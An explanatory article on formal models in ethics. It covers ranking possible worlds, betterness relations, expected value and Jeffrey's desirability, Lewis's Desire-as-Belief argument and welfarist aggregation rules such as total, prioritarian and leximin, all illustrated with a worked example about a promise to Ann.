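# Ranking possible worlds in ethics: formal models and their relation to utility theory

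## What does it mean to rank possible worlds?

Many formal models of ethics treat a moral choice as a choice between possible worlds. In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things could be, covering the whole past, present and future, including the agent's own act. In these models, an agent has several actions open to her. Each action, if she performed it, would make one possible world actual, and that world is the action's outcome. The modeler ranks these worlds from better to worse and uses the ranking to derive what the agent should do. Moral philosophers share this method with decision theorists, who study rational choice, and with social choice theorists, who study how the interests or opinions of many people can be combined into a single verdict.

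Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) presents a nearly minimal version of the picture. Brown assumes that for every available action, exactly one world would obtain if the agent performed it, so in effect she picks a world. Philosophers call this assumption counterfactual determinism, and it is open to doubt. If nobody tosses a certain coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed, and so no single world that would have obtained if someone had tossed it. Brown's ranking also covers every world, including those a given agent could never be in a position to choose, such as worlds in which she never exists. He admits that this is unrealistic but thinks it makes some sense to ask about such choices.

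### A promise to Ann

Suppose an agent has promised to help Ann. The agent could instead break the promise and help Ben and Cy, who would gain more from the help, or help nobody. These three actions lead to three worlds, Keep, Help and Neither.

| World | Ann | Ben | Cy | Total welfare | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 9 | 4 | 4 | 17 | kept |
| Help | 1 | 16 | 16 | 33 | broken |
| Neither | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | broken |

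The number under each name is that person's welfare level, meaning how well off they are in that world. Adding these numbers presupposes that a unit of welfare is the same amount for Ann as for Ben, which is a large assumption but a convenient starting point. Each world contains far more than the three people and the promise in the table, which lists only the respects in which the worlds differ. The worlds are assumed to be alike in everything else that matters.

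Someone who ranks worlds by total welfare gets the order Help, Keep, Neither. Someone who puts promises first ranks any world in which the agent keeps her promise above any world in which she breaks it, and uses total welfare only to compare worlds that are alike in that respect. This gives the order Keep, Help, Neither. Philosophers call this giving promises *lexical priority*, because a dictionary orders words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The two rankings differ only over Keep and Help. Even if Ben and Cy each had a welfare of 1,000 in Help, the promise-first ranking would still place Keep above it.

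A ranking of possible worlds can take account of acts as well as their effects, because an act is part of the world in which it occurs. Keeping a promise can therefore count in the ranking, even though it would not ordinarily be called a consequence of what the agent does. Brown quotes the philosopher James Dreier, who gives a general recipe for including such acts. If a moral theory forbids breaking promises, the theorist lists a broken promise among the bad consequences, and gives it lexically prior weight if the prohibition is absolute. Philosophers disagree about whether this recipe works for every moral theory.

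### Why whole worlds and not separate effects

A seemingly simpler alternative to ranking whole worlds is to list the good and bad effects of each action and compare the lists. Brown considers the obvious ways of doing this. Counting good things fails because one very good thing may be worth more than two moderately good ones. A better procedure divides the world into parts that do not overlap, gives each part a number for how good it is, and adds the numbers. This may work, but it assumes what philosophers call atomism, that the goodness of a whole equals the summed goodness of its parts. That assumption could fail, since two things might each be better than a third when considered alone and yet be worse than it in combination.

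Brown takes the warning from G. E. Moore, who claims in the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion" to the sum of the values of its parts. His example is a person's consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Consciousness alone does not have great value either, since much of what people are conscious of adds little value to their awareness. Yet consciousness of a beautiful object seems to Moore to be very valuable, far more so than the two parts added together. He uses "organic" only to mean that the value of a whole differs in this way from the sum of the values of its parts.

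Moore's principle still allows for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that if one part has value *a* and another has value *b*, the whole may have a further value *c* "as a whole", and its value all told is *a* + *b* + *c*. Moore applied this to punishment. A person's wickedness is bad and so is his pain, but Moore thought that the two together in one life make a fitting combination. Suppose, using invented figures, that the wickedness is worth −10, the pain −5 and the combination +8. The total is −7, which is better than the −10 of unpunished wickedness, even though punishment adds a second bad thing. Other philosophers say instead that the parts change in value when combined, so that *c* belongs to one of them, but the two accounts can always reach the same total.

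None of this proves atomism false. Moore's cases rest on intuition, and he offers the beautiful object partly to illustrate what his principle means, whether or not it is a true instance. Someone who rejects his intuitions can keep adding up the values of the parts. But the cases do show that additivity is a substantive moral claim, and Brown ranks whole worlds so that the framework does not settle such a claim in advance. A theorist who accepts additivity can still rank worlds by a sum, as the total-welfare ranking does. Ranking whole worlds is necessary for anyone who dislikes Help because Ann has 1 while Ben and Cy have 16, since the gap between Ann and the others is not a feature of any one person's welfare.

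### Better, equal and unranked

The central notion in all these models is the betterness relation. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, writes it with two blanks, "_ is better than _", each to take the name of an object. For formal purposes it is handier to start from "at least as good as", for which logicians write ≽, because the other comparisons follow from it:

- x is *better* than y (x ≻ y) if x ≽ y and it is not the case that y ≽ x;
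- x and y *tie*, or are equally good (x ~ y), if x ≽ y and y ≽ x;
- x and y are *incomparable* if neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x.

A relation is reflexive if everything bears it to itself; for example, every world is at least as good as itself. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is a *preorder*. A preorder is *complete* if no two items are incomparable, meaning that at least one of any two is at least as good as the other. The labels vary between authors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a complete preorder a "total preorder" or "weak ordering", while Brown calls it a "complete order", noting in a footnote that "preorder" would be stricter. All of these allow ties. A linear ordering allows no ties between distinct items, which is more than most moral theories need.

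Both rankings of the promise case are complete preorders. A cautious person drawn to both might have an incomplete one. She counts one world as at least as good as another only when it ranks at least as high in both. She puts Keep and Help above Neither but leaves them unranked relative to each other.

Any improvement to one of two tied worlds, however small, breaks the tie, but it need not make incomparable worlds comparable. Suppose x and y tie, and x⁺ is an improved version of x. Then x⁺ ≽ x and x ≽ y, so x⁺ ≽ y by transitivity. If y ≽ x⁺ also held, then x ≽ x⁺ would follow from x ≽ y, and x⁺ would be no improvement. So x⁺ is better than y. By total welfare, for example, Help ties with a world in which Ann, Ben and Cy have 1, 20 and 12, and one more unit for anyone in either world makes that world the better one. But if Ben's welfare in Help rises from 16 to 17, the cautious person still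 cannot rank Help against Keep, even though Help has improved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a preference ranking. Some can be closed in exactly one way, and these usually exist because the person has not yet thought or learned enough. Others could be closed in several ways, and others cannot be closed at all. Its example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. When worlds are ranked by how good they are rather than by what someone prefers, a gap that further knowledge would close means only that we don't know part of the ranking, which may itself be complete.

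Transitivity looks harder to give up than completeness. Broome holds that it is a matter of logic that the comparative of any property ("taller", "wetter", "better") is transitive. Brown's *Better never to have been believed* (2011) gives an example of what happens without transitivity. It criticizes David Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm. On Brown's reading, Benatar weighs both a person's pleasure and her pain when she exists in both of the worlds being compared, but only her pain when she is missing from one of them. Suppose Jemima does not exist in world A, exists in B without feeling pleasure or pain, and exists in C feeling only pleasure. A and B are then equally good for her, and so are A and C, because she feels no pain in any of these worlds. Yet C is better for her than B, because she exists in both and her pleasure therefore counts. Brown compares this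 to saying that Claire is taller than Bob although both are the same height as Anne.

The trouble arises because the considerations that matter depend on which pair is being compared. Broome's argument can be challenged on the same point. It assumes that each world has its own degree of goodness, as each person has a height, and transitivity follows from that. Some philosophers deny this assumption. Brown reports a well-known sequence from Larry Temkin, which starts with two years of torture and ends with an extremely long period of mild discomfort from a hangnail. Each step makes the pain slightly milder and much longer, so each experience seems at least as good as the next, yet many people judge the torture to be worse than the hangnail. Brown finds this gradual intransitivity less strange than Jemima's. Most formal models rule out both kinds. If x is better than y, y is better than z and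 z is better than x, then each option is worse than another, so none of them is best.

A ranking of worlds contains only comparisons, but Broome argues that it still captures which worlds are good or bad, because calling something good already compares it with some standard. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew," for example, means that it would have been worse had you forgotten it. In the promise case, Neither is bad compared with what the agent could have done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), many moral philosophers have held instead that a complete list of what is better than what would still leave out what is good. Either way, comparisons are enough for choosing between available actions.

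### Better worlds and right acts

An *axiology* is a theory of which things are better than which. A theory of right action is a theory of which acts an agent may or must perform. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, distinguish the two and observe that guidance on how to act usually comes from theories of right action. Consequentialism joins them by holding that an act is right if and only if no available act has a better outcome or, in Brown's version, if and only if its outcome is best. The total-welfare ranking implies that the agent ought to break her promise only if we add the claim that she ought to bring about the best world she can.

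According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore held in 1903 that "one ought to do x" simply means that x will produce the most good possible, which would make the link between axiology and right action true by definition. Bertrand Russell soon persuaded him otherwise. People can dispute the claim that one ought to do whatever produces the most good, but on Moore's definition it would mean only that what produces the most good produces the most good. Moore continued to believe the claim, but no longer as a definition.

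The two kinds of theory are separate, so people can agree on one and disagree on the other. One person may accept the total-welfare ranking, on which Help is the best of the three worlds, but insist that the agent must keep her promise anyway. Another may accept the promise-first ranking and tell the agent to bring about the best world. Both tell her to help Ann, so one cannot tell from their advice alone how they rank the worlds.

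### From worlds to prospects

So far we have assumed that the agent knows which world each action would produce. But an outcome is an entire world, and as Brown points out, a real agent has almost no chance of knowing which one would follow from an action, even if there is a fact about it. She has only degrees of belief about which world would follow, so an action presents her with a *prospect*, a probability distribution over possible worlds, which economists call a lottery. Brown sets prospects aside for simplicity and asks only which acts are right given their actual outcomes.

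The usual way of bringing them back in is to weight and add. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, first define the best action as the one whose consequences have the greatest value, counting everything that follows from it. For an uncertain world they replace this with the action *a* that has the greatest expected value,

Σ p(c | a) · v(c),

where the sum runs over all possible consequences *c*, v(c) is the value of *c*, and p(c | a) is the probability of *c* if the agent does *a*. They have in mind the true probability, a matter of how the universe works, whereas Brown speaks of the agent's own degrees of belief. The formula is the same on either reading.

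The formula requires more than an order of worlds. Suppose the agent might reach Ben and Cy too late. If she sets out, the result is Help with probability *p* and otherwise Neither. With total welfare as the measure of value, setting out has an expected value of 33*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 + 24*p*, and keeping the promise has a value of 17. Setting out is better whenever *p* is above one third. Another person might put the worlds in the same order but value Help at 18, only slightly above Keep. For her, setting out has an expected value of 9 + 9*p*, which exceeds 17 only when *p* is above eight ninths. At even odds, she favors keeping the promise, while someone who measures value by total welfare favors setting out, although they rank the worlds in the same order.

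Utility theory studies rankings of prospects and the conditions, or axioms, under which numbers assigned to worlds can represent those rankings. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, writing in 1944, were among those who designed it for the preferences of a rational person. Broome argues that moral philosophers can use it too, because its formal structure fits any relation that satisfies its axioms, and he believes that betterness satisfies at least many of them. He borrows only this structure and does not claim that it is good for people to have what they prefer, which he treats as a separate question.

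## What do these models mean by "desirable"?

"Desirable" can refer to several relations, and the axioms of utility theory do not determine which one a modeler is describing. Someone who ranks Keep above Help might mean that a certain person prefers Keep, that she would prefer it if she knew more, that it is fitting to prefer it, or that Keep is better. These relations differ in what they explain and in how well they support the formal properties of a ranking.

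### Preference, ideal preference, fittingness and betterness

Actual preferences are the easiest to observe, since people reveal some of them by choosing. They also help explain behavior, as when the agent goes to Ann because she prefers Keep. But they need not form a preorder. Suppose someone cannot taste a single grain of sugar, and each cup of coffee in a long series has one more grain than the last. She is indifferent between any two neighboring cups but may prefer the first cup to the final one, in which case her indifference is not transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that preference logic usually concerns the preferences of rational individuals, while psychologists apply it to preferences revealed by behavior. A bigger difficulty for ethics is that people also prefer things out of spite or ignorance, which does not seem to make the world they prefer better.

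"Desirable" could mean what a person would prefer if she had the facts and reasoned well, rather than what she actually prefers. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, gives a simple version, on which the good is what one desires in ideal circumstances. Such accounts allow that people can be mistaken about what is good, and still explain why they tend to pursue what they judge good. They also make transitivity more plausible, since a careful reasoner who found a cycle in her preferences would have some reason to revise them. But it is hard to specify what makes a person ideal. Full information might leave a cruel person cruel. If we add that an ideal person cares about the right things, we must already know which things those are, and the account no longer explains goodness. Two ideal people might also disagree, and each would then have her own ranking.

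Other philosophers, following Franz Brentano, say that one thing is better than another when it is fitting, or correct, to prefer it. This ties value to preference without making it depend on what anyone happens to prefer. It also allows gaps in the ranking, because it may be just as fitting to prefer Keep to Help as to prefer Help to Keep, even after a small improvement to either. In the standard objection, a demon will torture Ann unless you prefer Neither to Help. You then have an excellent reason to prefer Neither, but Neither is still the worse world. Defenders reply that the threat makes the preference useful but not fitting. They must still explain that difference without relying on the notion of "better".

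The remaining option is to take betterness as basic. Even an ideal reasoner can then be wrong about it, and Broome's argument about comparatives supports transitivity directly, though not completeness. This reading explains less than its rivals because it leaves open what makes one world better than another, how we find out, and why anybody should care.

Formal models can often be built without choosing between these readings. *Semantic Analyses of Normative Concepts* (1975) develops a logic for what is to be preferred under a system of norms and points out that a person's own preferences have the same logical structure. This assumes that the person meets some minimal conditions of rationality, so it does not cover everything people actually prefer.

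Broome complains in *Lessons from economics* that economists confusingly use "utility" in two senses. Sometimes they mean a person's good, as when they call a social welfare function "utilitarian" because it adds up people's utilities. At other times they mean the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, so that by definition one thing has more utility for her than another if and only if she prefers it. Suppose a mother prefers a world in which her son gets an expensive treatment and she is poor for life. In the second sense, that world has more utility for her, however badly off she is in it. Anyone who takes "utility" to mean her good will wrongly conclude that she sacrificed nothing. Broome would reserve "good" and "wellbeing" for what benefits a person. This leaves open whether the numbers of expected utility theory nevertheless measure goodness.

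### From worlds to propositions

People usually compare propositions rather than whole worlds. They think, for example, that it would be better if the agent kept her promise, or if somebody helped Ben. Logicians treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. The set for "the agent keeps her promise" contains some very good worlds and some very bad ones, so a ranking of worlds does not by itself determine how two such sets compare.

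Suppose the agent will either keep her promise to Ann or stay at home, and a neighbor may or may not help Ben and Cy. Ben and Cy each have a welfare of 16 if the neighbor helps them and 4 if not. Total welfare then has four possible values.

| | Neighbor helps | Neighbor does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps her promise | 41 | 17 |
| Agent stays at home | 33 | 9 |

One strict rule ranks a proposition A above a proposition B only if every A-world is better than every B-world. Keeping the promise does not rank higher on this rule, because one world in which I keep it has a value of 17 and one in which I break it has a value of 33. A laxer rule compares only the best worlds in each set, and it ranks keeping the promise higher, by 41 to 33. *Semantic Analyses of Normative Concepts* adopts the best-worlds rule for one kind of preference, but acknowledges the odd result that "I pay my taxes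 or steal" ranks exactly as high as "I pay my taxes", provided that the best worlds in which I do either are worlds in which I pay. Van Benthem, Roy and Girard (2007), in *Everything else being equal*, define several intermediate rules, such as one that requires a better A-world for every B-world. None of these rules takes account of how likely the worlds are.

### Other things equal

A more familiar way to compare propositions is to hold everything else constant, which in the table means comparing worlds only within a column. Keeping the promise is better by 8 whether or not the neighbor helps, so it is better other things being equal.

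The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built *The Logic of Preference* (1963) on comparisons of this sort. He had little to say about worlds and worked with rules for rewriting sentences. If p P q stands for a preference for p over q, his principles, in the slightly simplified form that van Benthem and colleagues give, are these:

- *Asymmetry*: if p P q, then not q P p.
- *Transitivity*: if p P q and q P r, then p P r.
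- *Conjunctive expansion*: p P q if and only if (p and not q) P (q and not p).
- *Distribution*: preferring p to "q or r" amounts to preferring p to q and preferring p to r, and likewise when the "or" is on the left.
- *Amplification*: p P q if and only if (p and r) P (q and r) and also (p and not r) P (q and not r), for any r that does not occur in p or q.

Von Wright arrived at conjunctive expansion by thinking about change. Let p be "the agent keeps her promise" and q be "the neighbor helps Ben and Cy", and take someone who prefers q to p. If both are true, she would rather lose p than q. If only q is true, she would leave things as they are, and if only p is true, she would swap p for q. If neither is true, she would rather gain q without p than p without q. In every case she is comparing q without p, which has a total welfare of 33, with p without q, which has a total welfare of 17.

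Amplification holds other things equal. Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate it with rain gear. A person may prefer her raincoat to her umbrella and still give up the raincoat if keeping it meant losing her boots. That choice does not count against her preference, because only one of the options included the boots. The restriction on r is needed because putting p itself in place of r would make one of the comparisons involve "p and not p", which is true in no world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), amplification cannot be combined with the usual rule for substituting one sentence for another, and unlike von Wright's other principles it is missing from many later systems.

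The principle is also very demanding, because the preference must hold however the rest of the world is filled in. If Ann has recovered and no longer wants help, keeping the promise may do no good, and one such case defeats the general preference. In most cases, people probably mean only that keeping promises is better when other things are normal. Van Benthem and colleagues treat "normal" and "equal" as different notions with different logics. A preference that holds when things are normal allows exceptions, but someone has to specify which worlds are normal.

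### Jeffrey's average

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965, brings in probability instead. It applies the expected-value formula to propositions of every kind, so that the desirability of A is a probability-weighted average over the worlds in which A is true:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) · V(w).

Suppose the agent thinks the neighbor is as likely to help as not, whatever she does. Keeping the promise then has a desirability of ½ · 41 + ½ · 17 = 29, and staying at home has ½ · 33 + ½ · 9 = 21. Now suppose she comes to think the neighbor watches her house and mostly steps in when he sees her at home. She gives his help a probability of ¼ if she keeps the promise and ¾ if she stays at home. The desirability of keeping the promise falls to ¼ · 41 + ¾ · 17 = 23, and that of staying at home rises to ¾ · 33 + ¼ · 9 = 27. The order of the two propositions has reversed, although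 no world has changed in value and keeping the promise is still better whether or not the neighbor helps.

So for propositions, unlike worlds, desirability depends on belief. Whether the agent should act on it depends on what explains the probabilities. If staying at home causes the neighbor to come out, von Wright's comparison leaves out something she ought to consider. But perhaps she and the neighbor are both reacting to the weather, and her staying in is only a sign that he will help. Causal decision theorists, who weigh acts by what they bring about, would then say she should go to Ann. According to Hájek and Pettit's *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), David Lewis was a causal theorist about which acts to choose but still thought Jeffrey's average an adequate measure of how desirable a state of affairs is.

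Jeffrey's usual choice of zero makes desirability depend on belief in another way. He gave the value zero to the tautology, the proposition that is true in every world, because learning it is no news. V(A) then measures how welcome the news of A would be. In the case where the neighbor's help is a coin toss, if the agent is 50 percent confident that she will keep her promise, the average over all four worlds is 25, so keeping it scores +4 and staying at home −4. At 90 percent confidence the average is 28.2, and the scores become +0.8 and −7.2. At certainty, keeping the promise scores zero. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) compares this to surviving the day, which is not exciting news for someone who fully expected to survive, although news that they would not would be devastating. The ranking of the worlds stays the same throughout, because changing the agent's confidence moves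 only the zero point.

Preferences also differ in how much of the world they take into account. An *intrinsic* preference is between propositions considered by themselves, apart from their likely circumstances. An *all-things-considered* preference also takes into account everything that comes with them. It may be intrinsically better that Ann gets help than that she does not, but worse all things considered if helping her leaves Ben and Cy without help. The two kinds of preference are the same for possible worlds, which have no further circumstances to consider. Von Wright used "intrinsic" differently, for a preference that rests on a person's taste and not on any reason she could give. The two senses differ because someone can have a reason for preferring A to B considered by themselves.

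If desirability means goodness rather than one person's preference, it is less clear whose probabilities the average should use. *Semantic Analyses of Normative Concepts* proposes using the beliefs shared by the population that accepts the norms, much as a judge may hold a defendant to common knowledge about what to expect.

### What a ranking of propositions fixes

Jeffrey's formula derives a ranking of propositions from probabilities and desirabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker showed when probabilities and desirabilities can instead be derived from a ranking. The ranking must be a continuous, complete preorder of all propositions except the contradiction. Every proposition must also divide without end into more specific ones, so that no single world has a positive probability and integrals replace the sums. The ranking must also meet two further conditions, which are the most substantive.

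The first condition, *averaging*, requires that if A and B are incompatible and A is better than B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them, and if A and B tie, "A or B" ties with both. The second, *impartiality*, relies on a test of equal probability. Take two incompatible propositions A and B that tie, and a third, C, that is incompatible with both and either better or worse than they are. "A or C" ties with "B or C" only if A and B are equally likely. Impartiality requires that if this tie holds for one such C, it holds for all of them.

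Given these conditions, some probability function P and desirability function V represent the ranking by Jeffrey's formula. They are not the only pair that does. For suitable constants, the functions

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d) and P′ = P · (cV + d)

represent it equally well. The constants must satisfy ad − bc > 0, and cV + d must be positive everywhere and equal to 1 for the tautology. Mathematicians call the change from V to V′ a fractional linear transformation. Four worlds are too few to meet Bolker's conditions, but they are enough to show the effect. Below, each world starts with a probability of ¼ and the average of 25 has been subtracted from its value. The constants are a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/32 and d = 1.

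| World | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise kept, neighbor helps | 0.25 | 16 | 0.375 | 10.67 |
| Agent at home, neighbor helps | 0.25 | 8 | 0.3125 | 6.4 |
| Promise kept, no neighbor | 0.25 | −8 | 0.1875 | −10.67 |
| Agent at home, no neighbor | 0.25 | −16 | 0.125 | −32 |

Both pairs rank every proposition about these worlds in the same order, but they differ in their probabilities and in the value they give to keeping the promise. Under V, keeping it adds 8 whether or not the neighbor helps. Under V′, it adds 4.27 if he helps and 21.33 if he does not. So we cannot infer from the ranking alone that keeping the promise matters equally in the two cases, or even that the agent thinks all four worlds are equally likely.

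The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem determines utilities more tightly than Jeffrey's theory determines desirabilities. It starts from prospects with stated probabilities, and only the zero and unit of its utility scale are arbitrary, so ratios of utility differences stay the same. Jeffrey's desirabilities are fixed to the same degree if they have neither an upper nor a lower bound, because cV + d can then be positive everywhere only if c is zero.

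### Is desiring something believing it good?

If "desirable" means good, a rational person's desires should presumably match her beliefs about what is good. Lewis argued in two papers, published in 1988 and 1996, that the simplest form of this idea cannot be right. His target was a view opposed to David Hume, who had denied that there are necessary connections between beliefs and desires. For any proposition A, let Å be the proposition that A is good. The *Desire-as-Belief* thesis holds that, for any rational person and on a scale from 0 to 1,

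V(A) = P(Å).

The shorter version of Lewis's argument adds the premise that learning A does not change how desirable A is (*Invariance*). The thesis should hold both before and after an agent learns A, so V(A) equals P(Å) before and P(Å | A) afterwards. By Invariance these are the same number, so Å must be probabilistically independent of A.

But new evidence can easily destroy this independence. Let A be "the agent keeps her promise", and suppose that A and Å are independent, with a probability of ½ each. The four combinations of their truth and falsity then have a probability of ¼ each. If the agent learns that at least one of the two is true, one combination is ruled out and the other three have a probability of ⅓ each. P(Å) has risen to ⅔, while P(Å | A) is still ½. Although she has updated her beliefs as probability theory requires, she can no longer satisfy both the thesis and Invariance.

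Several replies dispute Invariance, and here the choice of scale matters. As the agent became more confident, the desirability of keeping the promise stayed at 29 when measured in total welfare but fell to zero when measured from Jeffrey's zero. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* keeps Jeffrey's convention that the tautology has a constant value, and concludes that Invariance is false in the theory Lewis was using. Lewis's defense was that a world is specific in every respect, including what is good in it, so a person can value it by its own built-in standard without consulting her opinions. The paper answers that this would require propositions that describe their own goodness, which a believer in Desire-as-Belief need not accept. This seems a stronger reply than the appeal to Jeffrey's zero, since a defender of Lewis could choose a different zero.

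Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the thesis and Invariance can both hold in a restricted setting. They treat each world as a pair, with all the non-evaluative facts in one part and all the facts about value in the other, and let the probability of the pair be the product of the probabilities of its parts. Learning a non-evaluative fact then never changes what a person believes about value. Lewis's example no longer applies, because "A or Å" mixes the two kinds of fact. The drawback is that people do seem to learn about value from non-evaluative facts. If a wise friend keeps only those promises that are worth keeping, the news that she kept one is evidence that keeping it was good. Bradley and List accept that such correlations may exist, but think that Invariance then loses its appeal, because it is unsurprising if learning A changes how we evaluate A.

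Hájek and Pettit let Å, the proposition that A is good, vary. Lewis assumed that it is the same for everybody, whatever they believe or desire. If "good" partly refers to the speaker's own state of mind, Å can change as her beliefs do, and Lewis's proof fails. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, since nothing would then make Å the proposition that A is *objectively* good. His objection has force against someone who takes betterness to be independent of our attitudes, but much less against someone who explains goodness by what a person would ideally desire, because that view leads us to expect some dependence on the person.

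Apart from Lewis's proof, Desire-as-Belief has a simpler defect. It confuses how sure we are that something is good with how good it is. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* illustrates this with two friends who fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save either one, and you find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. But if your confidence about one is 0.9, your confidence about both cannot be 1.8. At 0.95, saving the second friend would add only about 5 percent to the desirability of saving the first. The same example counts against versions of the thesis based on causal decision theory, which *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* had suggested as a way to avoid Lewis's result.

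Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness. If you are 90 percent sure that saving a friend has a goodness of 10, and otherwise think it worth nothing, your desire to save the friend should be 9, and your desire to save two such friends can be 18. Broome argues that this is consistent with decision theory and that followers and opponents of Hume should both accept it. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, challenges this by proving that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* argues that the thesis is consistent, but only if the content of a proposition such as "A is good to degree 10" can vary.

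## How can a ranking of worlds be built from people's welfare?

A common method records only how well off each person is in a world. Each world becomes a list of welfare levels, one per person, and a rule ranks the lists. In the promise case, with Ann first, Keep becomes (9, 4, 4), Help (1, 16, 16) and Neither (1, 4, 4). The lists leave out the promise itself, along with everything else that makes no difference to anyone's welfare. Economists and philosophers call the view that only welfare matters *welfarism*.

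### Total, average, root-sum and leximin

The *total* rule adds up people's welfare levels, and the *average* rule divides the total by the number of people. A *prioritarian* rule gives a benefit more weight the worse off the person who receives it. One simple version takes the square root of each level before adding, so raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the sum and raising someone from 16 to 17 adds only 0.12. *Leximin*, short for lexical maximin, compares the worst-off person in each world. If they are equally well off, it compares the next worst off, and so on.

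| World | Total | Average | Sum of square roots | Levels from worst off to best off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 17 | 5.67 | 7 | 4, 4, 9 |
| Help | 33 | 11 | 9 | 1, 16, 16 |
| Neither | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1, 4, 4 |

The total, the average and the root sum all give the order Help, Keep, Neither. The total and the average always agree when the worlds contain the same number of people. The root sum agrees with them here because Ben and Cy gain so much. Leximin gives Keep, Help, Neither, the same order as the promise-first ranking, although the promise plays no part in leximin. The two rankings would differ if Ann had 5 in Help, since leximin would then put Help first.

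The square root is only one possible degree of priority. For positive welfare levels *w*, economists often use the isoelastic family

S = Σ w^(1−α) / (1 − α),

with logarithms when α is 1. An extra unit for someone at level *w* then has a social value of w^(−α). If α is 0, S is the total, and if α is ½, it is twice the root sum. In the promise case, Keep overtakes Help once α exceeds roughly 1.23. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), a preprint, uses survey respondents' answers about how much an extra unit is worth to society at starting levels from 3 to 9.

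Without a rule, plausible judgments about fairness can form a cycle. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, gives an example with two people's welfare levels. The world (6, 6) seems better than (5, 9) because it is equal. (6, 7) is better than (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses. But (5, 9) may seem better than (6, 7), since both are unequal and (5, 9) has the larger total. Each rule in the table avoids the cycle by contradicting one of these judgments. Leximin contradicts the last, and the other three rules contradict the first. Wei's paper is also a preprint with no sign of peer review, but readers can check the example themselves.

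### Pareto, anonymity and separability

One can choose among rules by stating general conditions and finding out which rules satisfy them, rather than by looking at how they rank particular cases. The conditions below concern outcomes that are certain to occur.

Under *Pareto indifference*, two worlds are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. This rules out the promise-first ranking, which would place Keep above a world with the same welfare levels and a broken promise. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, defend the condition with an argument from Robert Goodin. Goodin suggests that if one world is better than another, it should be better for at least one person, since otherwise we might recommend changes that benefit nobody and harm some. Someone who thinks we should keep promises to the dead, even when this benefits nobody, will reject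 Goodin's premise.

Under *Strong Pareto*, a world is also better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. This rules out plain maximin, which compares worlds only by the welfare of the worst-off person. Maximin ranks Help and Neither as equal, although Ben and Cy each gain 12.

*Anonymity* holds that swapping people's welfare levels makes no difference to how good a world is. So Ann can't get extra weight because she is the agent's friend or because the agent promised to help her. With anonymity and strong Pareto, we can sort each world's welfare levels from lowest to highest and compare worlds place by place. Keep and Help both rank above Neither. But the lowest level is higher in Keep and the other two are higher in Help, so the two conditions don't rank Keep against Help.

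*Separability* is the principle that people whose welfare is the same in both worlds do not affect how the worlds compare. Maximin violates this too. It ranks Help and Neither as equal when Ann has 1 in both, but would rank Help higher if she had 20 in both. Separability also excludes rules that subtract a penalty for gaps in welfare between people. An egalitarian may think that raising Ben and Cy from 4 to 16 matters less when Ann is left far behind at 1 than when she is already at 16. A prioritarian cannot agree, because she thinks the weight of a benefit depends only on the level of the person who gets it.

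The total, the root sum and leximin satisfy all these conditions. Leximin fails only one further condition, *continuity*, which requires that very small changes in welfare never cause a jump in the ranking. Leximin ranks Help above Neither because Ann is at 1 in both and Ben and Cy are better off in Help. But if Ann's level in Help fell to 0.999, leximin would rank Neither above Help, so a loss of 0.001 to Ann would outweigh gains of 24 to the others. Many people who sympathize with the worst off find this too extreme.

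### Which welfare comparisons are meaningful?

All of this assumes that the welfare numbers are fully meaningful. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen introduced a framework that makes explicit how much information they carry. A *social welfare functional* takes each person's welfare function, which gives their welfare level in every world, and returns a ranking of the worlds. Most of the literature calls these levels "utilities".

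Suppose there are at least three worlds and the functional returns a ranking for every possible set of welfare functions. Suppose it also satisfies *independence*, so that its ranking of two worlds depends only on people's welfare in those two. Blackorby and Bossert report that if the functional satisfies Pareto indifference as well, it is welfarist, which means it applies the same ranking of lists in every case.

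We may be unable to measure everything that the numbers seem to represent. If two sets of numbers differ only in meaningless ways, a functional should give the same ranking for both. The table shows how some changes of scale affect the comparison of Keep and Help.

| Change to the numbers | Keep | Help | Better by total | Better by leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 4, 4 | 1, 16, 16 | Help | Keep |
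| Multiply Ann's levels by 10 | 90, 4, 4 | 10, 16, 16 | Keep | Help |
| Add 10 to Ann's levels | 19, 4, 4 | 11, 16, 16 | Help | Help |
| Replace 4 by 8 and 16 by 10 for everyone | 9, 8, 8 | 1, 10, 10 | Keep | Keep |

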